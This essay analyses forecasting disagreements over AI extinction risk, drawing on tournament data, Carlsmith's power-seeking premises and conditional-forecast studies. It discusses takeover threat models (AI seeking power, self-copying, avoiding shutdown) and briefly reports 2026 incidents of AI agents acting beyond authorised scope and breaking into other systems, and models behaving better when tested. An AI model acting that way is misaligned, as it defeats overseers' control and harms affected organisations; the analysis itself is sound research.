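Expecting AI to advance later probably explains little of the gap between the groups' extinction estimates by itself. Forecasters in the tournament predicted when an AI would pass a version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation. The superforecasters' median answer was 2060 and the experts' was 2045. Suppose the danger begins when an AI passes this test, and both groups expect the same small risk every year afterwards. The superforecasters would then expect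 40 dangerous years before 2100 and the experts 55, so the experts' estimate should be about 1.4 times as high (55 ÷ 40). For timing alone to explain an eightfold gap, the superforecasters would have had to expect the danger to begin around 2093.

Even when the median forecast has AGI arriving this century, a minority of forecasters may think it won't, and for them that delay removes nearly all the risk. But when the institute asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070, their median extinction estimate rose only to 1%.

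McCluskey's impression is broadly consistent with this. He guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful AI would become. If the same were true of extinction, closing half of the eightfold gap on a logarithmic scale would raise the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38% to about 1.1%. His guess was rough and not specifically about extinction, so the close match with 1% may be a coincidence.

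### Temperament and selection

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of biological and nuclear risk. Beliefs about language models can't easily explain this. Some people may be more inclined than others to expect disaster.

That disposition need not affect forecasts of AI progress. A gloomy person can expect a nuclear war and still think that AI is overrated. A better candidate for a common cause is a general willingness to give high probabilities to dramatic events, good or bad. People with this trait should have expected more progress in both AI and carbon capture, so they would have forecast AI well but carbon capture badly. Comparing each person's answers on both topics would help to distinguish this trait from a specific belief about AI.

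The way superforecasters qualified may have favoured people who doubted that great upheavals would happen. If most questions in their earlier tournaments ended without one, such people would have scored well and become superforecasters more often. They might then have applied the same doubts to AI.

Selection could also have raised the experts' estimates. Some people choose to study existential risk because they already think it is high, and their careers may give them a reason to keep thinking so. To the extent that this explains the gap, the superforecasters' estimates need not be too low. Researchers could test this by asking experts why they entered their field. If those who joined out of technical curiosity were as worried as those who joined out of fear, selection would be a poor explanation for the gap.

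### Experts missed too, and extinction raises separate questions

The experts also underestimated AI progress, yet they put the risk of extinction at 3%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.38%. Cautious forecasts of AI progress are therefore not enough to produce an extinction estimate as low as 0.38%. If the same caution lowers everyone's extinction estimate, it should have lowered the experts' as well. A reader who raises the superforecasters' estimate to correct for it should also raise the experts', though probably by a smaller factor.

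Some of the arguments for low extinction estimates had no obvious connection to AI progress, so high scores on mathematics tests don't refute them. Several teams stressed how hard it would be to reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes have about ten thousand members. Others thought an AI would have no reason to hunt down people who posed no threat to it.

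However, such arguments explain only a small part of the difference between the groups. The experts' median forecast for an AI catastrophe was already 5.6 times the superforecasters', and for extinction it was 7.9 times. The additional difficulty of killing nearly everyone therefore accounts for a further factor of only about 1.4.

Judgements about the last survivors may also depend on how capable someone expects AI to become. In reply to the argument about remote populations, some forecasters said AGI could develop technologies nobody has imagined. Someone who underestimates what AI will be able to invent may therefore overestimate how safe those populations would be.

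## Whether misjudging AI's speed implies misjudging alignment difficulty

Someone can accept that superforecasters underestimated AI progress and still defend their low extinction estimate, because predicting how soon AI will become powerful is a different task from predicting whether people will be able to control it. On this view, the missed forecasts are a reason to distrust superforecasters about timing, but not about danger. Testing this argument requires separating the parts of the extinction estimate that depend on AI's speed from the parts that don't.

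### Arrival, control and survival

The chance that powerful AI causes extinction, if it arrives by 2100, can be split into the chance that it escapes human control and the chance that it then kills nearly everyone. The full estimate is then:

P(extinction) = P(arrival) × P(loss of control, given arrival) × P(extinction, given loss of control)

Alignment difficulty mainly affects the chance of losing control. The formula leaves out the risk of people using an obedient AI to kill, which the tournament's question about extinction from AI presumably covered.

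The steps also need careful definitions. Scott Alexander, who used a similar breakdown on Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that early AI systems may be misaligned but too weak to do much harm. He added that if "misaligned AI" means the first AI able to kill everyone, the last step becomes certain by definition.

None of the tournament's resolved questions measured alignment difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the ones about AI as benchmarks and other indicators of progress, and an AI could get a perfect score in a mathematics exam whether alignment is easy or hard. The AI questions that the institute highlights for 2030 won't measure alignment difficulty either, since they concern the arrival of advanced AI, research spending, employment and the software industry's share of the US economy.

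Other tournament forecasts give a rough idea of where the two groups disagreed. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave a 75% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, while the median AI expert gave 87%. Participants weren't asked about loss of control, so the table uses AI catastrophe instead and assumes that AI won't cause one unless AGI exists. The last column shows each step's share of the disagreement on a logarithmic scale, because the steps' probabilities multiply.

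| Step | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' figure relative to superforecasters' | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2100 | 75% | 87% | 1.2 times | 7% |
| AI catastrophe, given AGI | 2.8% | 13.8% | 4.8 times | 76% |
| Extinction, given AI catastrophe | 18% | 25% | 1.4 times | 16% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 times | 100% |

On these figures, disagreement about whether AGI will arrive this century explains very little. If the superforecasters had been certain that it would, their extinction estimate would have risen only from 0.38% to about 0.51%. But the calculation is fragile, because only five AI experts answered the question about AGI and because medians don't multiply exactly. The person with the middle answer to one question may have an extreme answer to another.

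### Supposing that AGI arrives

A more direct test comes from a survey that the institute gave participants between November 2022 and February 2023, just after the tournament. The institute asked them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070 and then estimate the chance of extinction. Its definition of AGI was demanding, requiring either that cheap AI systems could completely replace human labour or that AI had transformed the world to a comparable degree.

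Supposing AGI arrives, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 1%. That is about 2.6 times their tournament estimate of 0.38%, but still well below the AI experts' 3%. This looks like good support for the reply, since superforecasters who granted the arrival of AGI were still less worried than experts who hadn't granted it.

That comparison isn't quite fair, because the experts' estimate also rises when they suppose AGI. Survey respondents had also given lower estimates in the tournament than the participants as a whole. The table therefore compares the same 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI experts before and after. Transformative AI again means growth of at least 15% in a year.

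| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from the tournament | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, supposing AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6.0 |
| By 2200, supposing AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2100, supposing transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3.0 |
| By 2200, supposing transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

When they supposed that AGI would arrive by 2070, superforecasters raised their estimate by a factor of 4.4 and experts raised theirs by a factor of 3. The experts' estimate fell from 8.9 times the superforecasters' to 6 times, so about four-fifths of the gap remained on a logarithmic scale (ln 6 ÷ ln 8.9 = 0.82). When both groups instead supposed transformative AI, defined by explosive economic growth, only about half remained. The gap was smaller in this case entirely because the experts thought explosive growth less dangerous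 than AGI. They may have reasoned that such fast growth would mean people still controlled the economy.

These results are harder to interpret because the institute asked for the probability of human extinction without specifying that AI had to cause it. In the tournament, the medians for extinction from any cause by 2100 were already 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts from all fields. Superforecasters and AI experts gave the same figures in the survey when they assumed AGI. Respondents probably had AI in mind, but anyone who took the question literally may have thought that AGI added little or no risk. The survey also involved no discussion or reward for accuracy, so people may have given it much less thought than their tournament forecasts.

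With those cautions, the survey shows how far a correction for timing alone could go. The superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance. If r is the risk of extinction by 2100 when AGI has not arrived by 2070, their answers imply:

0.225% = (13% × 1%) + (87% × r)

This makes r about 0.11%. A reader who otherwise agreed with the superforecasters would arrive at 0.47% if they thought AGI by 2070 was 40% likely, and at 1% if they were certain of it. To go above 1%, they would have to disagree with the superforecasters about the danger itself.

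### The premises of Carlsmith's argument

The tournament doesn't show what superforecasters thought about each step between the arrival of AI and disaster, but a separate project does. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote a report that divides the argument for AI risk into six premises. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, asked superforecasters to review the report and give a probability for each premise. Carlsmith (2023) compared their answers with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

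Each probability in the table is for an event happening by 2070, given that all the earlier premises are true. The superforecasters' figures are medians from May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: people can afford to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their strategic situation | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 90% |
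| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures: some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
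| Overall probability | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, including alignment difficulty. Multiplying the probabilities of those three gives 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith. Multiplying the other three gives 0.5% for the superforecasters and 25% for Carlsmith, a fiftyfold difference in the opposite direction.

The disempowerment premise accounts for more of that difference than any other. If the superforecasters had given it Carlsmith's 40% and kept their other estimates, the product of their medians would have been eight times as high. They also gave a much lower probability that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, but Carlsmith was less inclined to defer to them on this because he considered it largely a question of ethics.

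The superforecasters in this project thought that alignment would probably be hard, but that AI systems seeking power would usually do limited damage and would almost never take control permanently. Their low estimate, and therefore the reply, depends mostly on people's ability to contain misaligned AI. If the tournament's superforecasters reasoned similarly, evidence that alignment is hard would not refute them, because many of them already expected it to be.

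The overall probability of 1% was a separate median, and the medians for the premises multiply to only about 0.2%. In the first round, in September 2022, the premise medians multiplied to about 0.9%, while the median overall estimate was 0.3%. Multiplying a group's medians can thus give a figure several times too high or too low to summarize what its members believe.

Breaking an argument into many premises may also push estimates down, because forecasters often fail to assume fully that the earlier premises are true, or avoid giving any single premise a probability close to 100%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. For example, a reviewer estimating the disempowerment premise is supposed to imagine AI systems that have already caused a trillion dollars of damage while pursuing power. A reviewer who still pictures today's systems will find disempowerment much less plausible. Carlsmith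 added a survey question about whether the product of reviewers' premise probabilities differed from the estimate they would have given directly.

The first-round answers, which Carlsmith published, also show that superforecasters who were confident powerful AI was coming disagreed widely about its danger. Nine of the 21 gave the timelines premise a probability of at least 80%. One of the nine gave two conflicting totals for overall risk. The other eight gave totals ranging from 0.000009% to 15%, and half of them were at 0.2% or below.

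Between the first round and May 2023, the median for timelines rose from 67.5% to 80%, while the median for disempowerment fell from 13.5% to 5%. Superforecasters can evidently come to expect faster progress without worrying more about losing control. But the later figures include people who joined after the first round, so the changes don't show how any individual's opinion moved.

### Less time for safety work

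Faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, so it could raise the chance of losing control, though the reply treats the two as independent. If AGI arrives decades before superforecasters expected, researchers may not have solved alignment, and governments may not have worked out how to regulate it. Underestimating the speed of progress would then also have lowered the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of losing control.

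The size of this effect depends on how much a decade of preparation reduces the risk. Suppose that AI able to pass the tournament's Turing test arrives in 2035, rather than in 2060 as the median superforecaster expected, and that everything else is unchanged. If each decade of work would have halved the chance of losing control, losing 25 years of work multiplies that chance by 2^2.5, or about 5.7, which would raise the 0.38% estimate to about 2.2%. If each decade would have reduced the chance by only 10%, the multiplier is 1.3, and the estimate would rise to about 0.5%.

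Missed benchmark forecasts can't show how much preparation time matters. It matters less if researchers can do useful work only on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, because those systems don't exist until late. Fast progress also attracts money and researchers to safety work. Preparation time matters more if the bottleneck is something that takes a fixed amount of time, such as passing laws, negotiating treaties or training inspectors.

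The tournament's written arguments suggest that some low estimates depended on people having time to respond. One team reported that its more optimistic members expected regulation and control to develop if AI became a risk. Another team warned that people might not get many chances to correct a sufficiently powerful system. Forecasters who expect institutions to react to danger are assuming that institutions can keep up with AI, so they should be less confident if AI is moving faster than they expected, unless institutions have sped up too.

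A third team cited direct evidence from an earlier contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters there had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one with some connection to safety. The same pattern among superforecasters would make their estimate of extinction risk too low, since capability would be further ahead of safety than they thought. But the evidence on safety comes from a single benchmark, and the forecasters were a different group.

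If Alexander is right that people with estimates near 0.4% weren't thinking about lost preparation time, they may have left out something that should have raised their estimates. Superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress are a reason to correct those estimates upward somewhat, but the size of the correction depends on how useful the reader thinks preparation time is.

### AI far beyond human level

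Asking superforecasters to suppose AGI by 2070 may not reveal what they would believe if AI kept advancing quickly. Someone who gives AGI by 2070 a 13% chance may imagine it arriving in the 2060s after slow and visible progress. A world in which AGI arrives in the 2030s and AI far surpasses human abilities a few years later is much more alarming, and the survey's 1% estimate might not apply to it.

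The tournament can't settle this, because it didn't ask about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Alexander guessed that participants would have given superintelligence roughly even odds of following AGI. He thought their doubts about both AGI and superintelligence could explain why they expected fewer AI catastrophes than Metaculus forecasters did, even if they were no more optimistic about alignment. Those doubts couldn't fully explain their low estimates of extinction, so he inferred that they also thought AGI was more likely to kill many people than to kill everyone.

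His guess gives a rough sense of scale. If superforecasters thought that AGI by 2070 had a 50% chance of leading to superintelligence by 2100, and that only superintelligence could cause extinction, their 1% estimate implies a 2% risk of extinction if superintelligence arrives. For that risk to be 6%, which was the experts' estimate given AGI, superforecasters would have had to put the chance of superintelligence at only one in six. Some may have done so, though they weren't asked for that probability.

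The survey's estimates for 2200 are better evidence that expectations about speed after AGI matter. The superforecasters' median estimate rose from 1% by 2100 to 3% by 2200, while the experts' rose only from 6% to 7%. Going by these medians, superforecasters put about two-thirds of the risk after 2100, compared with one-seventh for the experts. The superforecasters seem to have expected any disaster to develop slowly, perhaps because AI would improve slowly after reaching human level or because people would hand over power gradually.

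If AI moves quickly after AGI, much of the danger that superforecasters placed in the next century could arrive in this one. A reader who accepted their 3% estimate of the risk by 2200 but expected all of that risk before 2100 would triple the superforecasters' conditional estimate for the risk by 2100, and the ratio between the groups would fall to about 2.3. On a logarithmic scale, supposing AGI by 2070 removes nearly a fifth of the original ninefold gap and extending the deadline to 2200 removes a little over two-fifths, which leaves nearly two-fifths.

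So the speed of AI progress could matter more than the rise from 0.38% to 1% suggests, if "speed" includes what happens after AGI. The evidence is modest, since the medians are round numbers and come from only 23 AI experts. The question also didn't specify AI as the cause, so some of the risk after 2100 may come from other dangers.

Good Judgment's superforecasters also gave a higher estimate for a later deadline. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 1%. They put the chance that people would lose control of AGI by 2200, with catastrophic results, at 6%, assuming it arrived by 2070. The two questions differ in their assumptions as well as their dates, so the deadline may explain only part of the increase.

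### Poor knowledge of AI

Critics can also argue that dividing the estimate into steps doesn't rule out an error common to all of them. If superforecasters underestimated progress because they knew too little about AI, the same ignorance could have distorted their views about control and survival. This may have happened in the tournament. A participant who commented on Carlsmith's article disputed that most of the tournament's superforecasters had studied the arguments in any depth, and said there was barely any arguing in their own group.

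Good Judgment's project is a useful comparison because its superforecasters had to review a long report about AI risk. Good Judgment classed 10 of the 21 first-round reviewers as AI experts. If ignorance of AI were the main reason for low estimates, these experts should have given higher ones than the other reviewers.

The AI experts' median overall risk was about 0.15%, lower than the 0.35% for the eight non-experts who gave an exact figure. The AI experts thought alignment was more likely to be difficult (65% compared with 40%), but they thought failures causing a trillion dollars of damage were much less likely (13.5% compared with 40%). The partly ethical last premise doesn't explain this difference, because multiplying each person's answers to the first five premises still gives a lower median for the AI experts (about 0.08%, compared with 0.26% for the others).

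The sample was small and the answers varied widely, so these differences could easily be due to chance. It is also unclear how much the people classed as experts knew about alignment in particular. But the results count against the idea that learning about AI makes superforecasters more worried at every step. Learning more can lead them to think that alignment is harder but that disaster is easier to prevent.

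Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, gives much higher estimates of AI risk. A few of its forecasters were superforecasters, and Samotsvety says most had read at least Carlsmith's report. They put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Good Judgment's superforecasters reviewed the same report and put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 1%. The different outcomes and dates probably don't explain the whole gap, so skilled forecasters can evidently read the same argument and reach very different conclusions.

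The choice of forecasters may explain some of this. Samotsvety recruited some members through social connections, which brought in more effective altruists. Selection is an even bigger problem in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, because the institute chose participants who disagreed. Concerned domain experts gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, while sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

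Carlsmith lowered his estimate of the risk somewhat after seeing the superforecasters' numbers, although their written arguments hadn't moved him much. He thought successful forecasters might have their greatest advantage in judging how much weight each consideration deserves, which is hard to show in a written argument. If so, readers can't dismiss a low estimate just because the reasons given for it seem weak. But this skill is also the hardest to verify without a track record on similar questions, and no one has one for predicting whether people can contain misaligned AI.

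The superforecasters' poor knowledge of AI therefore gives readers a reason to be less certain of every part of their estimate, but only a weak reason to raise every part. Anyone arguing for a higher probability of losing control of AI needs to identify a mistake the superforecasters made about control. Assuming that people will have decades to respond might be such a mistake, but underestimating a benchmark score is not.

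### Recent evidence on alignment

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on the difficulty of alignment is mixed. Some newer models have scored better than their predecessors on their developers' own ratings of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users. But these ratings come from tests of models that people can still supervise, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Researchers have also begun to use AI systems for parts of alignment research, which could help safety work keep pace with faster progress. This helps only if people can tell whether the results are right, which may become harder as the systems become more capable. Several times in 2026, AI agents acted outside the scope their developers had authorised, and in some cases they broke into other organisations' computer systems. These incidents show that developers don't fully control their systems, but they did not lead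 to anything close to permanent disempowerment. Superforecasters who thought that alignment would be hard and that people would contain the failures could have expected all of this, and so could someone who thinks containment will work only until AI systems become much more capable than the people trying to contain them.

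## What forecasters said they would believe if AI advanced faster

Researchers have asked superforecasters and experts for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume some other event has happened. For example, a forecaster might say in advance that they would put extinction risk at 1% if AI reached a certain milestone. If AI reaches that milestone, readers can use the 1% figure instead of guessing how the forecaster's estimate should change, or they can check whether the forecaster adopted it.

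### How a conditional forecast becomes a rule

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%. They give AI a 10% chance of passing some difficult test within three years, and say that the risk would be 1% if it did. Their estimate for the case where AI fails the test, r, follows from the other numbers:

0.38% = (10% × 1%) + (90% × r)

This makes r about 0.31%. The forecaster should therefore move up to 1% if AI passes and down to 0.31% if it fails.

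The average of the two conditional estimates, weighted by how likely each case is, must equal the present estimate. This is because AI will either pass the test or fail it, so the extinction risk from the two cases must add up to the total. If a forecaster's weighted average came to 0.5%, above their present estimate, they would expect their estimate to rise on average once the result arrived, so they should raise it now.

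By the same arithmetic, an event that a consistent forecaster gave probability p can multiply their risk estimate by at most 1/p. Even if all the risk lay in the futures where AI passes the test, the estimate after a pass would be only 0.38% ÷ 10%, or 3.8%. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the four AI achievements that they underestimated, so such an achievement could have raised their estimate at most about tenfold. The actual rise would depend on how closely they connected such achievements with extinction.

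### Sceptics and concerned participants in 2023

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a detailed attempt to collect such rules. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them.

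The two sides spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and holding video calls in which they summarised each other's views. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. They forecast the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

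Participants and organisers also proposed about 250 "cruxes", short-term questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. The organisers chose 33 for participants to spend about ten minutes each forecasting, and four to spend about an hour each on. Participants estimated how likely each event was and what the risk would be if it happened. The researchers used the averaging rule to calculate the risk if it didn't.

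The table shows the median answers to some of these questions, all of which concern events by 2030. Each number is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may not fit the averaging rule exactly.

| Event | Sceptics: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Concerned: chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% | 10% | 20% | 23.8% |
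| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| The computing power needed for leading results in a major field of AI falls 100-fold in a month | 2% | 0.30% | 0.10% | 15% | 32% | 23.1% |
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
| AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.25% | 1.30% | 0.10% | 5% | 17% | 23.4% |
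| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1.00% | 0.02% | 30% | 28% | 16.7% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 20% | 6% | 32.4% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% |

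The sceptics said that better performance by AI would hardly change their risk estimates. The question about new mathematical problems is the closest to the superforecasters' worst miss, the Mathematical Olympiad. A yes on that question would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.10% to 0.12%. A question about AI's coding ability made no difference to their median. They gave these answers just after the release of GPT-4, so they already knew that language models had improved quickly.

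Signs of danger would affect the sceptics far more. If evaluators found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, the sceptics' median risk estimate would rise tenfold. But they gave such a finding only a 1% chance, so they didn't expect to change their estimate much.

To find the most informative questions, Rosenberg and colleagues combined the size of each possible change in belief with its probability. For each side, the most informative question due by 2030 was whether people who thought like them would change their minds. These people were superforecasters for the sceptics and alignment researchers for the concerned participants. If people whose judgement they trusted changed their minds, new evidence would probably be the reason, so participants probably didn't mean that they would simply copy their peers.

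The concerned group gave a 30% chance that the superforecasters' median would reach at least 5%. This implies an average future median of at least 1.5%, about four times the 0.38% the superforecasters gave in 2022. Forecasters can't consistently expect their own estimate to rise on average, but they can expect someone else's to. The concerned participants were in effect predicting that the superforecasters would come to regard their own estimate as too low. The sceptics gave a 5% chance of the same rise, which implies an average of at least 0.25% and is compatible with 0.38% being right.

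No single question would bring the two sides much closer together. The most effective question, about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown, would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. A yes would raise one sceptic's estimate from 0.20% to 0.22% and one concerned participant's from 22.9% to 30.5%, pushing them further apart. Both thought a no was more likely, and that would bring them closer only because the concerned participant's estimate would fall to 19.4%.

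### Expectations over a thousand years

The sceptics gave low estimates of extinction risk even though they thought powerful AI would probably arrive this century. Their median chance that AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. But they expected a long delay after that before AI displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. They argued that some important tasks would still need people, that AI's physical abilities would lag behind its mental ones, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

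The researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Whole period | 30% | 40% |

The two groups' forecasts nearly agreed over a thousand years. One sceptic wrote in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that the group broadly considered even a 0.1% to 1% risk frighteningly high and expected it to rise substantially over longer periods.

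Even if faster progress brought the later harm into this century, the sceptics' extinction estimate would not necessarily rise much, because they thought extinction was a tiny part of the danger. Their median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 0.03% from people misusing AI, 0.02% from AI causing it intentionally and 0.01% from AI causing it unintentionally. These add up to 0.06%, about 0.8% of the 7.6% they gave to all bad outcomes before 2100. If the whole 30% risk of bad outcomes fell before 2100 and extinction kept the same share, the extinction risk would be about 0.24%. That share could well be larger, however, if the later dangers involve much more powerful AI.

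Forecasters disagreed about whether explosive economic growth would mean a higher or lower risk. The median sceptic put the risk at 0.5% if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and at 0.1% otherwise. But across both groups, ten people thought such growth would mean a higher risk, eight thought it would mean a lower one and four saw no difference. Those who expected a lower risk argued that AI could hardly produce so much growth unless people could control it.

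### AI and the risk of an epidemic

In a study of biological risk, forecasters' estimates depended more on AI's performance. The Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* in July 2025, with forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put this at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

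Most participants did not expect AI to reach this level until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had done so by April 2025. The experts had said that if this happened, they would raise their estimate fivefold, to 1.5%. That figure is their earlier conditional estimate, not one they gave after seeing o3's result.

Under the averaging rule, a person who puts the risk at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if AI reaches the threshold, can't consistently give the threshold more than a 20% chance (0.3 ÷ 1.5). People who expected AI to reach the threshold after 2030 could easily stay within that limit. Their risk estimate had been low partly because they thought the dangerous case unlikely, so their surprise about AI's ability was directly relevant to it.

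Forecasters raised their estimates less when asked about a different measure of AI's ability. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked forecasters to imagine that language models made novices five times as likely to succeed at a set of laboratory tasks. The median estimate of the probability of a major outbreak in 2028 slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. The study's definition of a major outbreak was also broader, since it included outbreaks that killed fewer people but caused $1 trillion of damage.

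Even in biology, the forecasters did not think more capable AI would necessarily cause more harm. The 2025 experts put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell back to 0.4% with stronger safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA.

### Faster AI research

In August 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published a pilot survey it had run with the institute. Ten superforecasters and eight people with experience of AI research or of forecasting AI progress estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029.

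The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which counts both increases in computing power and improvements in methods. If a new model uses twice as much computing power, and better methods have halved the power needed for a given result, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

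The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups supposed that AI could outdo human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' to 20.5%, so the two groups nearly agreed about speed.

The superforecasters and experts still disagreed about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of world energy consumption within a year. The superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5%, while the experts' were all above 18%. When asked to suppose that progress became three or even ten times as fast, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the gap remained. Some superforecasters doubted that such fast progress would mean artificial general intelligence, and they expected physical obstacles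 and human intervention to prevent the most extreme results.

The survey is only suggestive, because it had so few participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. It also didn't ask about extinction. But its results match those of the 2023 project, in which the two sides agreed that powerful AI was likely this century and disagreed about what would follow.

### Does extinction risk follow capability?

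In biology, it is fairly clear how better AI could lead to greater harm. If a language model can solve problems that normally require a virologist, more people may be able to make a dangerous virus. Safeguards could stop them, but the experts could still see which obstacle AI had removed and adjust their estimates.

Extinction would require much more of AI than winning a mathematics medal, and a medal would not settle the sceptics' doubts about whether AI would want to harm people, whether society would let it gain power, and whether it could kill everyone. They said that events bearing on those doubts, such as AI avoiding shutdown or progress in lethal technology, would raise their estimates by a factor of about four to ten. The tournament's superforecasters also raised their estimate from 0.38% to 1% when asked to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Extinction estimates therefore depend on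 what AI can do, but much less on its test scores than on evidence that it is becoming dangerous.

These answers support superforecasters who left their estimates almost unchanged after AI exceeded their benchmark forecasts. By the sceptics' own answers, one such result justifies only a small increase in their estimates of extinction risk. Several surprises together might justify a larger increase, but the researchers didn't ask participants what they would believe if several of the listed events happened.

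An outsider may also have reason to adjust more than the forecaster does. The sceptics' rules describe how an event would change their view of AI. When events they considered unlikely happen, an outsider learns something about the sceptics as well, and may doubt the rules themselves. Someone who misjudges how quickly AI will improve at mathematics could also misjudge how much that improvement matters.

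### Did forecasters follow their own rules?

The tournament participants who declined to change their forecasts in May 2023 may have been stubborn, but they may also have agreed with the sceptics in the 2023 project that better AI performance barely affects the risk.

Concerned participants in that project often expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their estimates. Yet six of the eleven lowered their estimates during the project, and three of those six cited growing attention to AI risk or the prospect of regulation. One of the three went from 60% to 30%. These participants seem to have underestimated how much political developments would affect their estimates, though they didn't strictly contradict themselves, since general political attention isn't the same as a particular policy.

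The study of laboratory skills provides a better test, because Parry and Williams's team returned to the same forecasters after a surprising result. Active Site, a nonprofit, had randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus language models for tasks used in reconstructing a virus. Before the results came out, the 77 forecasters' median predictions were that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the language-model group would complete all three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

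Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters re-estimated the risk of a major outbreak. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Lowering the estimate made sense, because the forecasters had learned that AI had helped less than they expected. But this doesn't show that individuals changed their estimates by as much as they had said they would. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, which may have influenced them.

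The trial is also an exception to the pattern of underestimating AI. Parry and colleagues found that superforecasters overestimated how well the language-model group would do, with a median forecast of 16%, but virologists were much further off at 40%. The differences between groups were not statistically significant. Still, the superforecasters' caution about AI seems to have helped them predict whether good test performance would translate into practical results.

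### How far to trust the stated rules

Critics can object that people don't know how they would react to events they have only imagined. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether such forecasts are accurate. Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never occurs.

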